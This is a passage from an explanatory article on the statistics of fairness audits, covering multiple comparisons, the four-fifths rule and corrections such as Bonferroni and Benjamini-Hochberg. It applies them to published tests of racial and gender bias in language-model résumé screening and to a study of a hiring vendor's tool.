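# Why auditing many subgroups almost guarantees some finding of disparity

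## How audits compare groups, and why chance alone produces gaps

A fairness audit, or bias audit, measures and compares how an AI system treats different groups of people. Auditors examine software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers, supports medical decisions or predicts which defendants will reoffend. They look for disparities, such as a group that gets fewer interviews than others or one for which the system makes more mistakes. A subgroup is any set of people whom an audit compares with others. Its members may share one attribute, as women do, or several, as Black women over 50 do. A subgroup defined by two or more attributes is called an intersectional group.

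An audit that covers many subgroups will nearly always report a disparity somewhere, even when the system treats everyone alike. Much of this is due to chance. A few more or fewer selections can change a small group's selection rate a lot, and the more groups an auditor checks, the more likely it is that at least one will show a gap by chance. Two other causes don't depend on chance. In very large samples, even a difference too small to matter will be statistically significant, and some measures of fairness cannot be equal across groups that have different rates of the outcome the system predicts.

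### A small audit of a hiring tool

Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes three of the men and two of the women on to a recruiter. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, here 30% for men and 20% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the women's is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires both calculations in audits of hiring software in New York City.

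The usual American standard for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the intent. Four federal agencies issued the rule in 1978 to help them decide which employers to look at first. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) considers the guidelines that contain the rule unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them.

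A ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule, but the rule's main statistical weakness is that the ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare this firm with one that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The ratios are identical, but the larger firm's numbers are stronger evidence of a disparity. If the small firm had picked one more woman and one fewer man, it would have shown adverse impact against men. The EEOC's 2024 text of the guidelines makes some allowance for this. A gap that fails the four-fifths rule may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, while a smaller gap may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

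Auditors judge statistical significance by the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups truly had the same chance of selection. The auditor chooses a significance level in advance, usually 5%, and reports a disparity when the p-value falls below it. Courts have used 10%, 5% and 1%. Fisher's exact test, a standard method, works out how the same number of selections could have fallen between men and women by chance. For the small firm it gives a p-value of 1, since five people cannot split more evenly than three and two. For the larger firm it gives about 0.14, so the gap is not significant at 5% even with 100 applicants of each sex. With 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, the p-value drops below one in a million (own calculations).

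An even-handed tool can fail the four-fifths rule by chance, especially when the groups are small. If every applicant, man or woman, has a 25% chance of selection and there are ten applicants of each sex, one sex's selection rate will be below four-fifths of the other's in about 78% of audits. With 100 of each, this happens in about 36% of audits, and with 1,000 of each, in about 0.4% (own calculations). A year after the rule appeared, Greenberg (1979) showed in *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* that in many situations it leads to large errors in both directions, including findings of impact where all groups have the same true rate.

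Fixed thresholds on other measures have the same defect. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) randomly split COMPAS, a widely used set of records on US criminal defendants, into training and test data 20 times. Each time, they trained a model and compared every subgroup's rate of favourable predictions with that of everyone else. For one small intersectional group, a threshold of ten percentage points flagged unfair treatment in roughly half the splits, while a significance test gave the same result in all of them. In census data on income, they found the opposite error, in which a large group's gap fell below the threshold even though sampling noise could not explain it.

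Ferrara and colleagues describe the four-fifths rule as a difference of 0.2 between rates, but the rule uses a ratio of 0.8. In Raghavan and Kim's figures, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the rule with a ratio of 0.75, though the rates differ by only half a percentage point. Another employer passes with rates of 90% and 73%, a gap of 17 points, because the ratio is 0.81.

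### How the comparisons multiply

A false finding is a disparity that an audit reports where none exists. It differs from the "false positive rate", which is an error rate of the audited system, such as how often it predicts reoffending for people who do not reoffend. At the 5% level, a test of a perfectly fair system produces a false finding one time in twenty. The chance of false findings rises as an auditor makes more comparisons, an effect called multiplicity.

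The number of groups to compare grows quickly when attributes are combined. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe a European case with six attributes: three that divide people in two (such as white or non-white), gender in three categories, nine ethnic backgrounds, and twelve nationalities or localities. These make 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 intersectional groups, not counting age, which the law also protects. Even if every attribute has only two categories, n attributes make 2^n groups, so ten make 1,024.

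If an auditor tests each of the 2,592 groups at the 5% level, a perfectly fair system will yield about 130 false findings on average (0.05 × 2,592 = 129.6; own calculation). This average holds whether or not the tests are related to one another, but it assumes each group is large enough for its test to reach the nominal 5% rate, and many would be too small. An audit of 10,000 people would have fewer than four per group on average. In groups that small, a single decision changes the selection rate by 25 percentage points or more, so impact ratios vary widely by chance, while an exact test almost never gives a significant result.

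Auditing several jobs and using several measures of fairness multiplies the number of comparisons again. An employer that compares ten groups in each of 20 jobs by three measures makes 600 comparisons, and should expect about 30 false findings if its tools are fair by all three (own calculation).

Often the more pressing number is the chance of at least one false finding, because one may be enough for a headline or a lawsuit. In a single test of a fair system the chance of avoiding a false finding is 0.95. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one carries no information about the others, these chances multiply, and all m tests come out clean with probability 0.95^m. The chance of at least one false finding is therefore

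1 − 0.95^m

That gives 40% for ten tests, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. It passes one half at the fourteenth test (own calculations).

The four-fifths rule is even more likely to flag chance gaps, because it doesn't include a significance test. If an audit compares seven groups of 100 applicants, and every applicant has the same 25% chance of selection, the lowest group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the highest group's roughly 97% of the time (own calculation, using a normal approximation).

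In practice, groups overlap. A Black woman is counted in the tests for women, for Black applicants and for Black women, so an unlucky sample of Black women lowers all three results. False findings therefore cluster in some audits. The average number per audit stays at 0.05 × m, but more audits have none than if the tests were independent, and a few have many. If all m tests examined the same people in the same way, the chance of at least one false finding would remain 5%. In general, that chance is between 5% and m × 5% (or 100%, if that is lower), and when results tend to rise and fall together, it is usually lower than for independent tests.

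Results can be dependent even when the groups are separate. New York City's rule compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, so if that rate is high by chance, all the other impact ratios are lower.

### Two corrections, worked by hand

Auditors can limit false findings by controlling either of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability that an audit makes at least one false finding. For m independent, uncorrected tests of a fair system at the 5% level, it equals 1 − 0.95^m. The false discovery rate is the expected share of an audit's findings that are false, counted as zero when there are no findings. The two rates are equal if no disparity exists, because every finding is then false. If some disparities are real, the false discovery rate can be much lower than the family-wise error rate, which makes a limit on it easier to meet.

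The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests at 5%, the cut-off becomes 0.05/10 = 0.005. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, because the chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances, which is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. The limit holds whether or not the groups are independent, although overlap tends to make the correction stricter than necessary. Himmelreich and colleagues, by contrast, present the correction as one for independent groups and warn that overlapping groups need more care.

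The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a cut-off of (k/m) × 0.05. The next step is to find the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its cut-off. The auditor then reports the group at that rank and every group with a smaller p-value. Here are both methods on ten invented p-values (own calculations):

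| Rank | p-value | Below 0.05, no correction | Bonferroni, cut-off 0.005 | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | finding | finding | 0.005 | finding |
| 2 | 0.004 | finding | finding | 0.010 | finding |
| 3 | 0.017 | finding | – | 0.015 | finding |
| 4 | 0.019 | finding | – | 0.020 | finding |
| 5 | 0.031 | finding | – | 0.025 | – |
| 6 | 0.042 | finding | – | 0.030 | – |
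| 7 | 0.18 | – | – | 0.035 | – |
| 8 | 0.35 | – | – | 0.040 | – |
| 9 | 0.62 | – | – | 0.045 | – |
| 10 | 0.88 | – | – | 0.050 | – |

Without correction, the audit has six findings. Bonferroni leaves two and Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four. The third-smallest p-value, 0.017, is above its Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off of 0.015 but still counts as a finding, because the fourth meets its cut-off and the method also counts every result with a smaller p-value.

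The procedure chooses the cut-off that gives the longest list of findings while keeping the estimated share due to noise at or below 5%. If the auditor reports every p-value up to 0.019, ten tests of a fair system would produce 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 false findings on average. The audit has four findings at that cut-off, so the estimated share is 0.19/4, or 4.75%. Raising the cut-off to 0.031 would add a fifth group but increase the estimate to 0.31/5, or 6.2%. Raising it to 0.042 would add a sixth and increase the estimate to 0.42/6, or 7%.

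The 5% limit is an average over many audits. It does not identify which of the four findings might be false, and in any one audit the share of findings that are false may be well above 5%. Dependence between tests also matters more here than for Bonferroni. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that in large samples the limit holds for groups that share no members. For groups that overlap in any way, their proof covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as selected or rejected. The p-values then depend on each other positively, which is enough for the limit to hold.

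Either correction reduces power, the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size when it exists. Suppose the tool truly selects 30% of men and 20% of women, and 300 of each apply. A single test at the 5% level detects the gap about 81% of the time, but using Bonferroni's cut-off for ten groups lowers that to about 51% (own calculations).

### Gaps that no correction removes

Findings of disparity can have different causes, which need different remedies. Sampling noise accounts for the 78%, the 97% and the 130 false findings above. A correction for multiple comparisons addresses it by requiring a gap so large that noise would rarely produce one, even across that many comparisons.

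Very large samples create a different problem, because they can make even a small difference statistically significant. Suppose a tool selects 25% of one group and 24.5% of another, for an impact ratio of 0.98. With 100 people in each group, the difference would not be significant. With a million in each, the p-value is below one in a trillion, far below the Bonferroni cut-off of about 0.00002 for 2,592 tests (own calculations). The correction does not remove this finding because the difference is real, and the p-value of a real difference shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Raghavan and Kim note that a significant result can be as much a sign of a large sample as of discriminatory behaviour, and that courts therefore weigh the size of a gap along with its significance.

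Auditors can avoid this problem by testing whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance, the largest disparity they decide in advance to accept, instead of testing for exact equality. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the half-point gap would not be a violation, whatever its p-value against zero. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) build a test on this idea in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*. They set its cut-off for the hardest case, where the true disparity exactly equals the tolerance, and show that for any smaller disparity the chance of a false alarm falls towards zero as data accumulate. With more data, a system with trivial gaps therefore becomes less likely to fail this test, but more likely to fail a test against zero. Statistics cannot determine the tolerance, which remains a legal or ethical judgement.

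A tolerance also distinguishes two claims that auditors often conflate. Flagging a group means declaring that its disparity exceeds the tolerance, while certifying it means declaring that the disparity is within the tolerance. (Tang and colleagues' "violation certification" is flagging in this sense.) Each claim needs its own evidence, and an audit may not have enough for either. For example, the data from the firm with ten men and ten women don't justify flagging the tool or calling it fair.

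The remaining cause is that the measures can conflict. A base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome a model predicts. Suppose 40% of one group and 25% of another are qualified for a job, and a tool selects exactly the qualified people. It makes no errors, but its impact ratio is 0.63 (own calculation). It could equalise the selection rates only by rejecting qualified people or selecting unqualified ones, which is why Himmelreich and colleagues object to measures that can be improved by making predictions known to be wrong. Measures of error can also conflict with one another, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Correcting for multiplicity does not remove these gaps, because they follow from the base rates and would remain even if the auditor had data on every person concerned.

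An auditor can determine the verdict by choosing which measure to report. Ferrara and colleagues warn that such selective reporting could hide real bias, and they ask auditors to report every measure they tested. Readers can also use the full list to count the tests, and they need that number to apply either the Bonferroni or the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

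## Résumé tests of language models: a thousand rankings and 361,000 résumés

In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, showed racial bias when it ranked job applicants. A month later Lerner's *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, written for the recruiting firm interviewing.io, re-examined the figures and concluded that ChatGPT probably wasn't racist. Both conclusions went further than the data allowed, because Bloomberg applied the four-fifths rule, which a perfectly fair ranker would usually have failed, and Lerner treated statistically insignificant results as evidence of fairness.

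### A thousand rankings for each job

Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti ran the test and published their code and data as Bloomberg's *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024). For each of four jobs (HR specialist, software engineer, retail manager and financial analyst), they had GPT-4 write eight résumés, then edited them to show the same education, years of experience and last job title. They used voter records and census data to compile 800 names, 100 for each of eight groups (men and women with distinctively Asian, Black, Hispanic or white names). In each trial, the reporters randomly assigned each résumé a name from a different group, shuffled the résumés and asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to rank them against a real job advertisement. They ran about 1,000 trials for each combination of job and model, making eight tests in total.

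The shuffling matters because language models can be very sensitive to the order of résumés. *Fragile preferences* found that GPT-4o-mini chose women over men 54.8% of the time, but chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. With shuffled résumés and random names, even a model that always picked the first résumé would favour no group on average.

Bloomberg counted how often each group's names ranked first. Black women's names came first for software engineer 11% of the time, 36% less often than the most successful group's. Bloomberg's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, reports that Asian women's names came first for financial analyst more than twice as often as Black men's. Which groups came out ahead varied by job. FlowingData, a data visualisation site, repeated Bloomberg's claim that GPT-3.5's preferences would fail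 benchmarks for job discrimination, meaning the four-fifths rule. According to Lerner, Bloomberg found racial bias in seven of the eight tests, all except GPT-4's ranking of retail managers.

### What a fair ranker would have scored

If a ranker ignores names, each group has a 1/8 chance of coming first, so it should come first about 125 times in 1,000 rankings. The standard deviation of each group's count is √(1,000 × 1/8 × 7/8), or about 10.5. Only one group can come first in each ranking, so a high count for one group leaves fewer first places for the others. This makes the gaps between groups slightly wider than the 10.5 figure suggests, and they behave like gaps between independent normal variables with a standard deviation of √125, or about 11.2.

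The impact ratio reaches 0.8 when the lowest and highest counts are about 111 and 139, a gap of 28 places, or 2.5 standard deviations. Among eight independent normal variables, the gap between the lowest and the highest averages 2.85 standard deviations. A fair ranker therefore fails the four-fifths rule in about 65% of tests. Over eight tests, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.35^8, which is above 99.9%. A fair ranker would fail about five of the eight on average, and seven or more in about 17% of such experiments (own calculations), so seven failures out of eight are weak evidence that a ranker is unfair.

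Running more rankings would have been an easy fix. With 3,000 rankings per test, a fair ranker would fail the rule about 5% of the time, and with 10,000, less than once in a million tests (own calculations). GenderBench's *HiringBloomberg*, a later benchmark built from Bloomberg's résumés, advertisements and names, runs 8,000 prompts by default. It also includes each question twice, with men's and women's names swapped, so that differences between résumés cancel out.

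### The re-analysis

Lerner used the chi-squared test, which compares all eight counts with the expected 125 at once. For each group the method squares the difference from 125 and divides by 125, then adds up the results. A fair ranker gets a total of about 7 on average and exceeds 14.1 only 5% of the time. These are Lerner's p-values:

| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
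| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |

Two of the eight tests show a disparity, both for GPT-3.5, with p-values far below Bonferroni's cut-off of 0.00625 for eight tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the same two. The financial analyst result also fits Bloomberg's description, since a fair ranker would put one group first twice as often as another in fewer than one test in 100,000 (own calculation). GPT-3.5 treated names differently for these two jobs, as Lerner's table shows, although the article's title says that ChatGPT isn't racist.

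Lerner's article gives two p-values for GPT-4's software engineer rankings, 0.2442 in the text and 0.1658 in the table, though neither is significant. A more important discrepancy concerns GPT-3.5's rankings for the same job. Bloomberg reported that Black women's names came first in 11% of them, 36% less than the leading group's share, which implies that the leader had about 17%. Whatever the other six counts were, 1,000 rankings with those shares would give a p-value of about 0.004 or lower, and still below 0.05 after allowing for rounding. Lerner's p-value of 0.4736 would require a ratio of at least 0.72 between the lowest and highest groups, whereas Bloomberg's percentages imply 0.64 (own calculations). The two accounts cannot both describe the same 1,000 rankings, so the result for this job remains open. Before publication, Lerner asked Bloomberg for data and clarification and offered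 to retract the criticism if it proved mistaken, but the article records no reply.

The six results above 0.05 do not show that the models were fair. Suppose that a model truly put one group first 10% of the time and the other seven about 12.9% each. The impact ratio would be 0.78, which breaches the four-fifths rule, but a chi-squared test on 1,000 rankings would detect the difference only about 35% of the time, or about 12% with Bonferroni's cut-off (own calculations). Lerner acknowledges in a footnote that 10,000 rankings might have shown bias, yet the table's FALSE entries are supposed to mean that there is none. For GPT-4, combining the four p-values by Fisher's method gives 0.11, or 0.13 with the figure from the text (own calculations), which neither establishes bias nor rules it out.

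A test of all eight groups at once can also miss a simple pattern. Suppose each of the four groups of men came first 115 times and each of the four groups of women 135 times. A chi-squared test across the eight groups gives a total of 6.4 and a p-value of 0.49. If the auditor had planned from the start to compare men with women, the same counts would give 460 against 540 and a p-value of 0.01 (own calculations). This could matter for Bloomberg's claim that GPT seldom put men first for HR and retail jobs, because Lerner's p-value of 0.2229 for retail managers is for all eight groups. A significant result across eight groups shows that some groups differ, but not that race is the reason, and for HR specialists the preference Bloomberg described was largely for women.

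### When the sample is 361,000

An, Huang and colleagues (2024) used far more data in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They randomly recombined the work histories, education and skills from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs into about 361,000 fictitious résumés. They then randomly gave each one a name that signalled a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man or a white man, with equal numbers in each group. Average qualifications should therefore be almost identical across the four groups. GPT-3.5 scored the résumés one at a time from 0 to 100.

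On a 100-point scale, Black women scored 0.379 points higher than white men, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower, all with p-values below 0.001. The researchers also combined these three groups into a single "minority" category, which scored 0.099 points above white men (p below 0.05).

A gap this small can be significant because chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If, for illustration, individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, then with about 90,000 white men and 271,000 others, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is about 0.04 points. A gap of 0.099 is roughly two and a half times that, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. In a study of 1,000 résumés with the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.73 points, and the same gap would have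 a p-value of about 0.89. With either sample size, a randomly chosen member of the combined group would score higher than a randomly chosen white man about 50.3% of the time (own calculations).

The 0.099 is also a poor summary, since it averages bonuses of 0.379 and 0.223 for the two groups of women with a penalty of 0.303 for Black men. Comparing all Black candidates with all white candidates obscures that penalty too, giving a gap of only −0.074 (p below 0.1). The study's main analysis makes six comparisons, including these two, so the Bonferroni cut-off would be 0.0083. The results for the three separate groups meet it, as does the overall gap of 0.452 points in favour of women. The Black-white gap does not, and the 0.099 probably doesn't either, since An and colleagues report its p-value only as below 0.05.

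They then divided the sample by politics and found a significant minority advantage in two Democratic states but not in three Republican ones. They call this suggestive, which is about right. When a result is barely significant in the full sample, splitting the sample will often leave it significant in one part and not the other, even if the true gap is the same in both.

For the journal version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, An, Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b score the résumés. All five models gave women higher scores. The penalty for Black men was less uniform. The abstract attributes it to "many models". The researchers' VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), attributes it to most models in one place and describes it as consistent across all five in another.

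### Small gaps near a cut-off

Employers usually interview applicants who score above some cut-off, so the effect of a small gap in scores depends on how many applicants it moves across that cut-off. An and colleagues tried six cut-offs. At a score of 80, which about 35% of résumés reached, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women were 1.4 points more likely, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. In the version with five models, such differences ranged from about one to three percentage points.

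Most of GPT-3.5's scores were multiples of five, which helps explain how an average penalty of 0.3 points lowers the pass rate by 1.4 percentage points. The penalty is more like six in every 100 Black men receiving a score five points lower, rather than every man losing 0.3 points. Most of those six stay on the same side of the interview cutoff, but those who drop from 80 to 75 lose the interview.

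The effect of a score gap also depends on how high the cutoff is. If scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of ten, a penalty of 0.3 points lowers a group's chance of being in the top 35% by about 3% in relative terms, and its chance of being in the top 1% by about 8% (own calculations). A gap that hardly matters when an employer interviews a third of applicants could therefore matter more when hundreds compete for a few places.

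Even so, the four-fifths rule would not flag GPT-3.5's scores at the 80-point cutoff. The pass rates are roughly 36.3% for Black women and 33.2% for Black men, an impact ratio of 0.91. A simple significance test of the 1.4-point gap between Black and white men, with about 90,000 résumés in each group, gives a p-value below one in a billion (own calculations). Bloomberg's data, by contrast, had ratios below 0.8 that chance could easily produce.

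Few applicants could notice a gap of 1.4 percentage points, but it adds up across many of them. A Black man who sends 50 applications to employers using this model and cut-off would pass about 16.6 screenings on average, against 17.3 for an otherwise similar white man. Among 100,000 Black applicants, the gap means 1,400 fewer interviews (own calculations). VoxDev's article estimates that 150,000 Black men in the US labour force could be affected, even if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs. That estimate applies one model's behaviour at one cut-off to the whole country, so it is more an illustration of scale than a prediction of harm.

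An auditor who wants to allow for trivial gaps therefore has to choose the tolerance's units carefully. Every gap that An and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 would fall within a tolerance of one point on the score, but several would exceed a tolerance of one percentage point in the pass rate.

### Fourteen models, 2023 to 2026

Comparing separate groups of applicants is an inefficient way to detect small differences. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes research in which impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions. Swapping names on otherwise identical applications was more informative and showed that 11 models rated women and minorities slightly higher.

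Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used such pairs to test 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers gave each model one profile at a time and asked for a yes or no on a phone screen. Only the discordant pairs, in which the two profiles received different answers, are informative about bias. If a model has no preference, these should split evenly, like coin tosses. GPT-3.5 answered yes for only the white-named profile in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named profile in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

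The table shows eight of the 14 models. A positive gap favours white names and a negative one Black names.

| Model | Callback rate | Gap (points) | Pairs favouring white / Black name | Significant at 5% | After Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 / 443 | yes | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 / 2,183 | yes | yes |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 / 895 | yes | yes |
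| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 / 354 | yes | yes |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 / 881 | yes | no |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | yes | no |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 / 1,183 | no | no |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | 871 / 904 | no | no |

Ten of the 14 models show a racial gap that is significant at the 5% level, nine in favour of Black names and one in favour of white names. The gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant under Bonferroni's cut-off for 14 tests, 0.0036. A small difference can separate a finding from a null result. Gemini's gap is significant at 5% and Claude 3 Haiku's isn't, though the net difference between them is six pairs out of 24,024.

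Pairing, like a larger sample, makes a test more sensitive, so even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. Grok's gap of 0.40 points has a p-value of about 0.02 when the answers are compared in pairs. The p-value would be about 0.38 if the same answers had come from two unrelated groups of 24,024 applicants (own calculations).

Gao and colleagues ran the same comparison for men and women on 13 of the models. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women, and two showed no significant gap. The gap for one of the ten, Gemma-4-31B, is no longer significant after correction. Their stated Bonferroni cut-off for these tests is 0.005, but it should be 0.0038 for 13 models. The results are the same with that cut-off, and also with the cut-off of 0.0019 that applies if race and sex are treated as a single family of 27 tests (own calculations).

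Of the 27 gaps tested, 21 are significant at 5% and 18 remain so after correction for multiple testing. If all the models were fair, one or two would be significant on average, so multiple testing explains very little of this pattern. The four-fifths rule would flag only one gap: Claude 3 Haiku called back roughly 28% of women and 22% of men, a ratio of 0.79 (own calculations from the published rates). GPT-3.5, which accepted nearly everyone, would comfortably pass the rule on race, with a ratio of about 0.98. Yet it rejected about 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with white names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

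Gao and colleagues report that their main result is a reversal across model generations, from favouring white names to favouring Black ones. The evidence that most later models favour Black names is fairly good, since all 13 have gaps in that direction, including those whose gaps aren't significant. But the claim about the earlier generation is based only on GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023. They also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest that both tendencies come from how developers train models after the initial stage. That pattern depends heavily on GPT-3.5. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation is 0.31, which is not significant, and without GPT-3.5 it is −0.07 (own calculations).

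The statistical intervals may also be too narrow, because Gao and colleagues account for several pairs sharing a job posting but not for the repeated use of the same names. If a model is biased against a few particular names, thousands of pairs can make that look like a precise finding about a whole race. All 14 models were also tested with names from the same lists, so any peculiarity in the lists could skew their results in the same direction.

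### How repeated tests become headlines

News stories about audits usually lead with the largest gap, which tends to overstate the true difference when many gaps are measured. In Bloomberg's design, a fair ranker's lowest impact ratio across the eight tests would typically be about 0.7 (own calculation). A reporter could then accurately write that a model ranked a named group first 30% less often than another for a named job, even though the model had ignored names.

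Percentages that summarise many tests are also easy to misread. University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) reported that language models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. These are percentages of tests, not of applicants. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes 27 tests covering three models and nine occupations, so women's names were favoured in three tests. The 85% figure would be the same whether the models favoured white names by a wide margin or a very small one.

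Chance does not explain some contradictions between headlines. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, and Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. Both results are significant enough to survive any reasonable correction. But one team asked for a score out of 100 and the other for a yes or no, and they used different résumés and jobs. They may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI updated. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the effects of such differences between tests can be as large as demographic bias. A larger sample makes the estimates of these effects more precise but does not remove them. An auditor has to vary the wording, the format and the jobs to find out whether a preference comes from the model or the test, though each variation adds comparisons.

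## A hiring vendor audited across 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined software recommendations about real job applicants, unlike the résumé tests, which gave language models invented ones. The data came from pymetrics, which screens applicants for large employers, and cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the findings.

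If an auditor pools all the applications, every racial group passes the four-fifths rule. But testing each position separately shows adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of the positions with enough data, or 10.6% after a correction for multiple comparisons.

### How games become a recommendation

Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scores applicants from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those who play more like the employees. The tool recommends applicants who score above 0.5.

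The vendor's tool recommends an average of 58.2% of the applicants for a position, and employers usually reject the rest without further consideration. Some employers sort the scores into three or five bands instead of two, so the study's single cut-off simplifies how they use the tool. The vendor also reuses an applicant's results for up to 330 days. The study found that applicants were rejected everywhere they applied more often than chance would explain. This pattern did not appear in an experiment at 108 large employers.

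The games contain no overt information about race, and pymetrics tries to remove disparities from each model before clients use it. A model that passes a check for disparities can still produce a gap later, because job applicants may differ from the people in the check.

### Position by position

In the pooled data, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants, is 0.525/0.583, or 0.90. With this many applications, chance cannot explain a gap of 5.8 percentage points, but the ratio is well above 0.8.

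US guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis for each position. They counted a group as adversely affected only if it failed two tests. Its impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and its selection rate had to be significantly lower than that of the most selected group. For the second test they used the statistic

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

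where s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the group in question, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The gap is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96.

Suppose a tool recommends 60% of 800 White applicants and 45% of 200 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75 and z is 3.8, so the position counts as a finding. At the same rates with 80 White and 20 Black applicants, z is only 1.2, so the position does not count (own calculations). In simulations reported in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, adding a significance test to the four-fifths rule eliminated many false findings.

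The researchers tested only positions in which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the false discovery rate to 5%:

| Group | Positions tested | Findings before correction | Findings after correction | Share of findings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 60% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 63% |
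| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 13% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 24% |

The percentages are shares of the positions tested for each group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, applies the 10.6% to all the jobs in the dataset, but 82 of 1,746 would be 4.7%. In the paper, 25.9% of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to such positions. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), mistakenly gives the first figure, rounded to 26%, as the share of applicants.

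The share of applications is more than twice the share of positions partly because positions with more applications are easier to flag. The 82 flagged positions each drew about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with roughly 200 for the average position tested (own calculations). Some smaller positions may have equally wide gaps that the test could not detect.

Breaking the results down by occupation leaves very few positions in some categories. After correction, architecture and engineering has the highest rate of adverse impact against Black applicants, at 25%, but that is two of eight positions. The rate for computer and mathematical jobs is 16.7%, or eight of 48 positions.

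### Why most Hispanic findings disappear

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure leaves more of a group's findings significant when many of the group's p-values are very small. Wide gaps and large numbers of applicants both produce very small p-values, and the groups differed in gap size and number of applicants.

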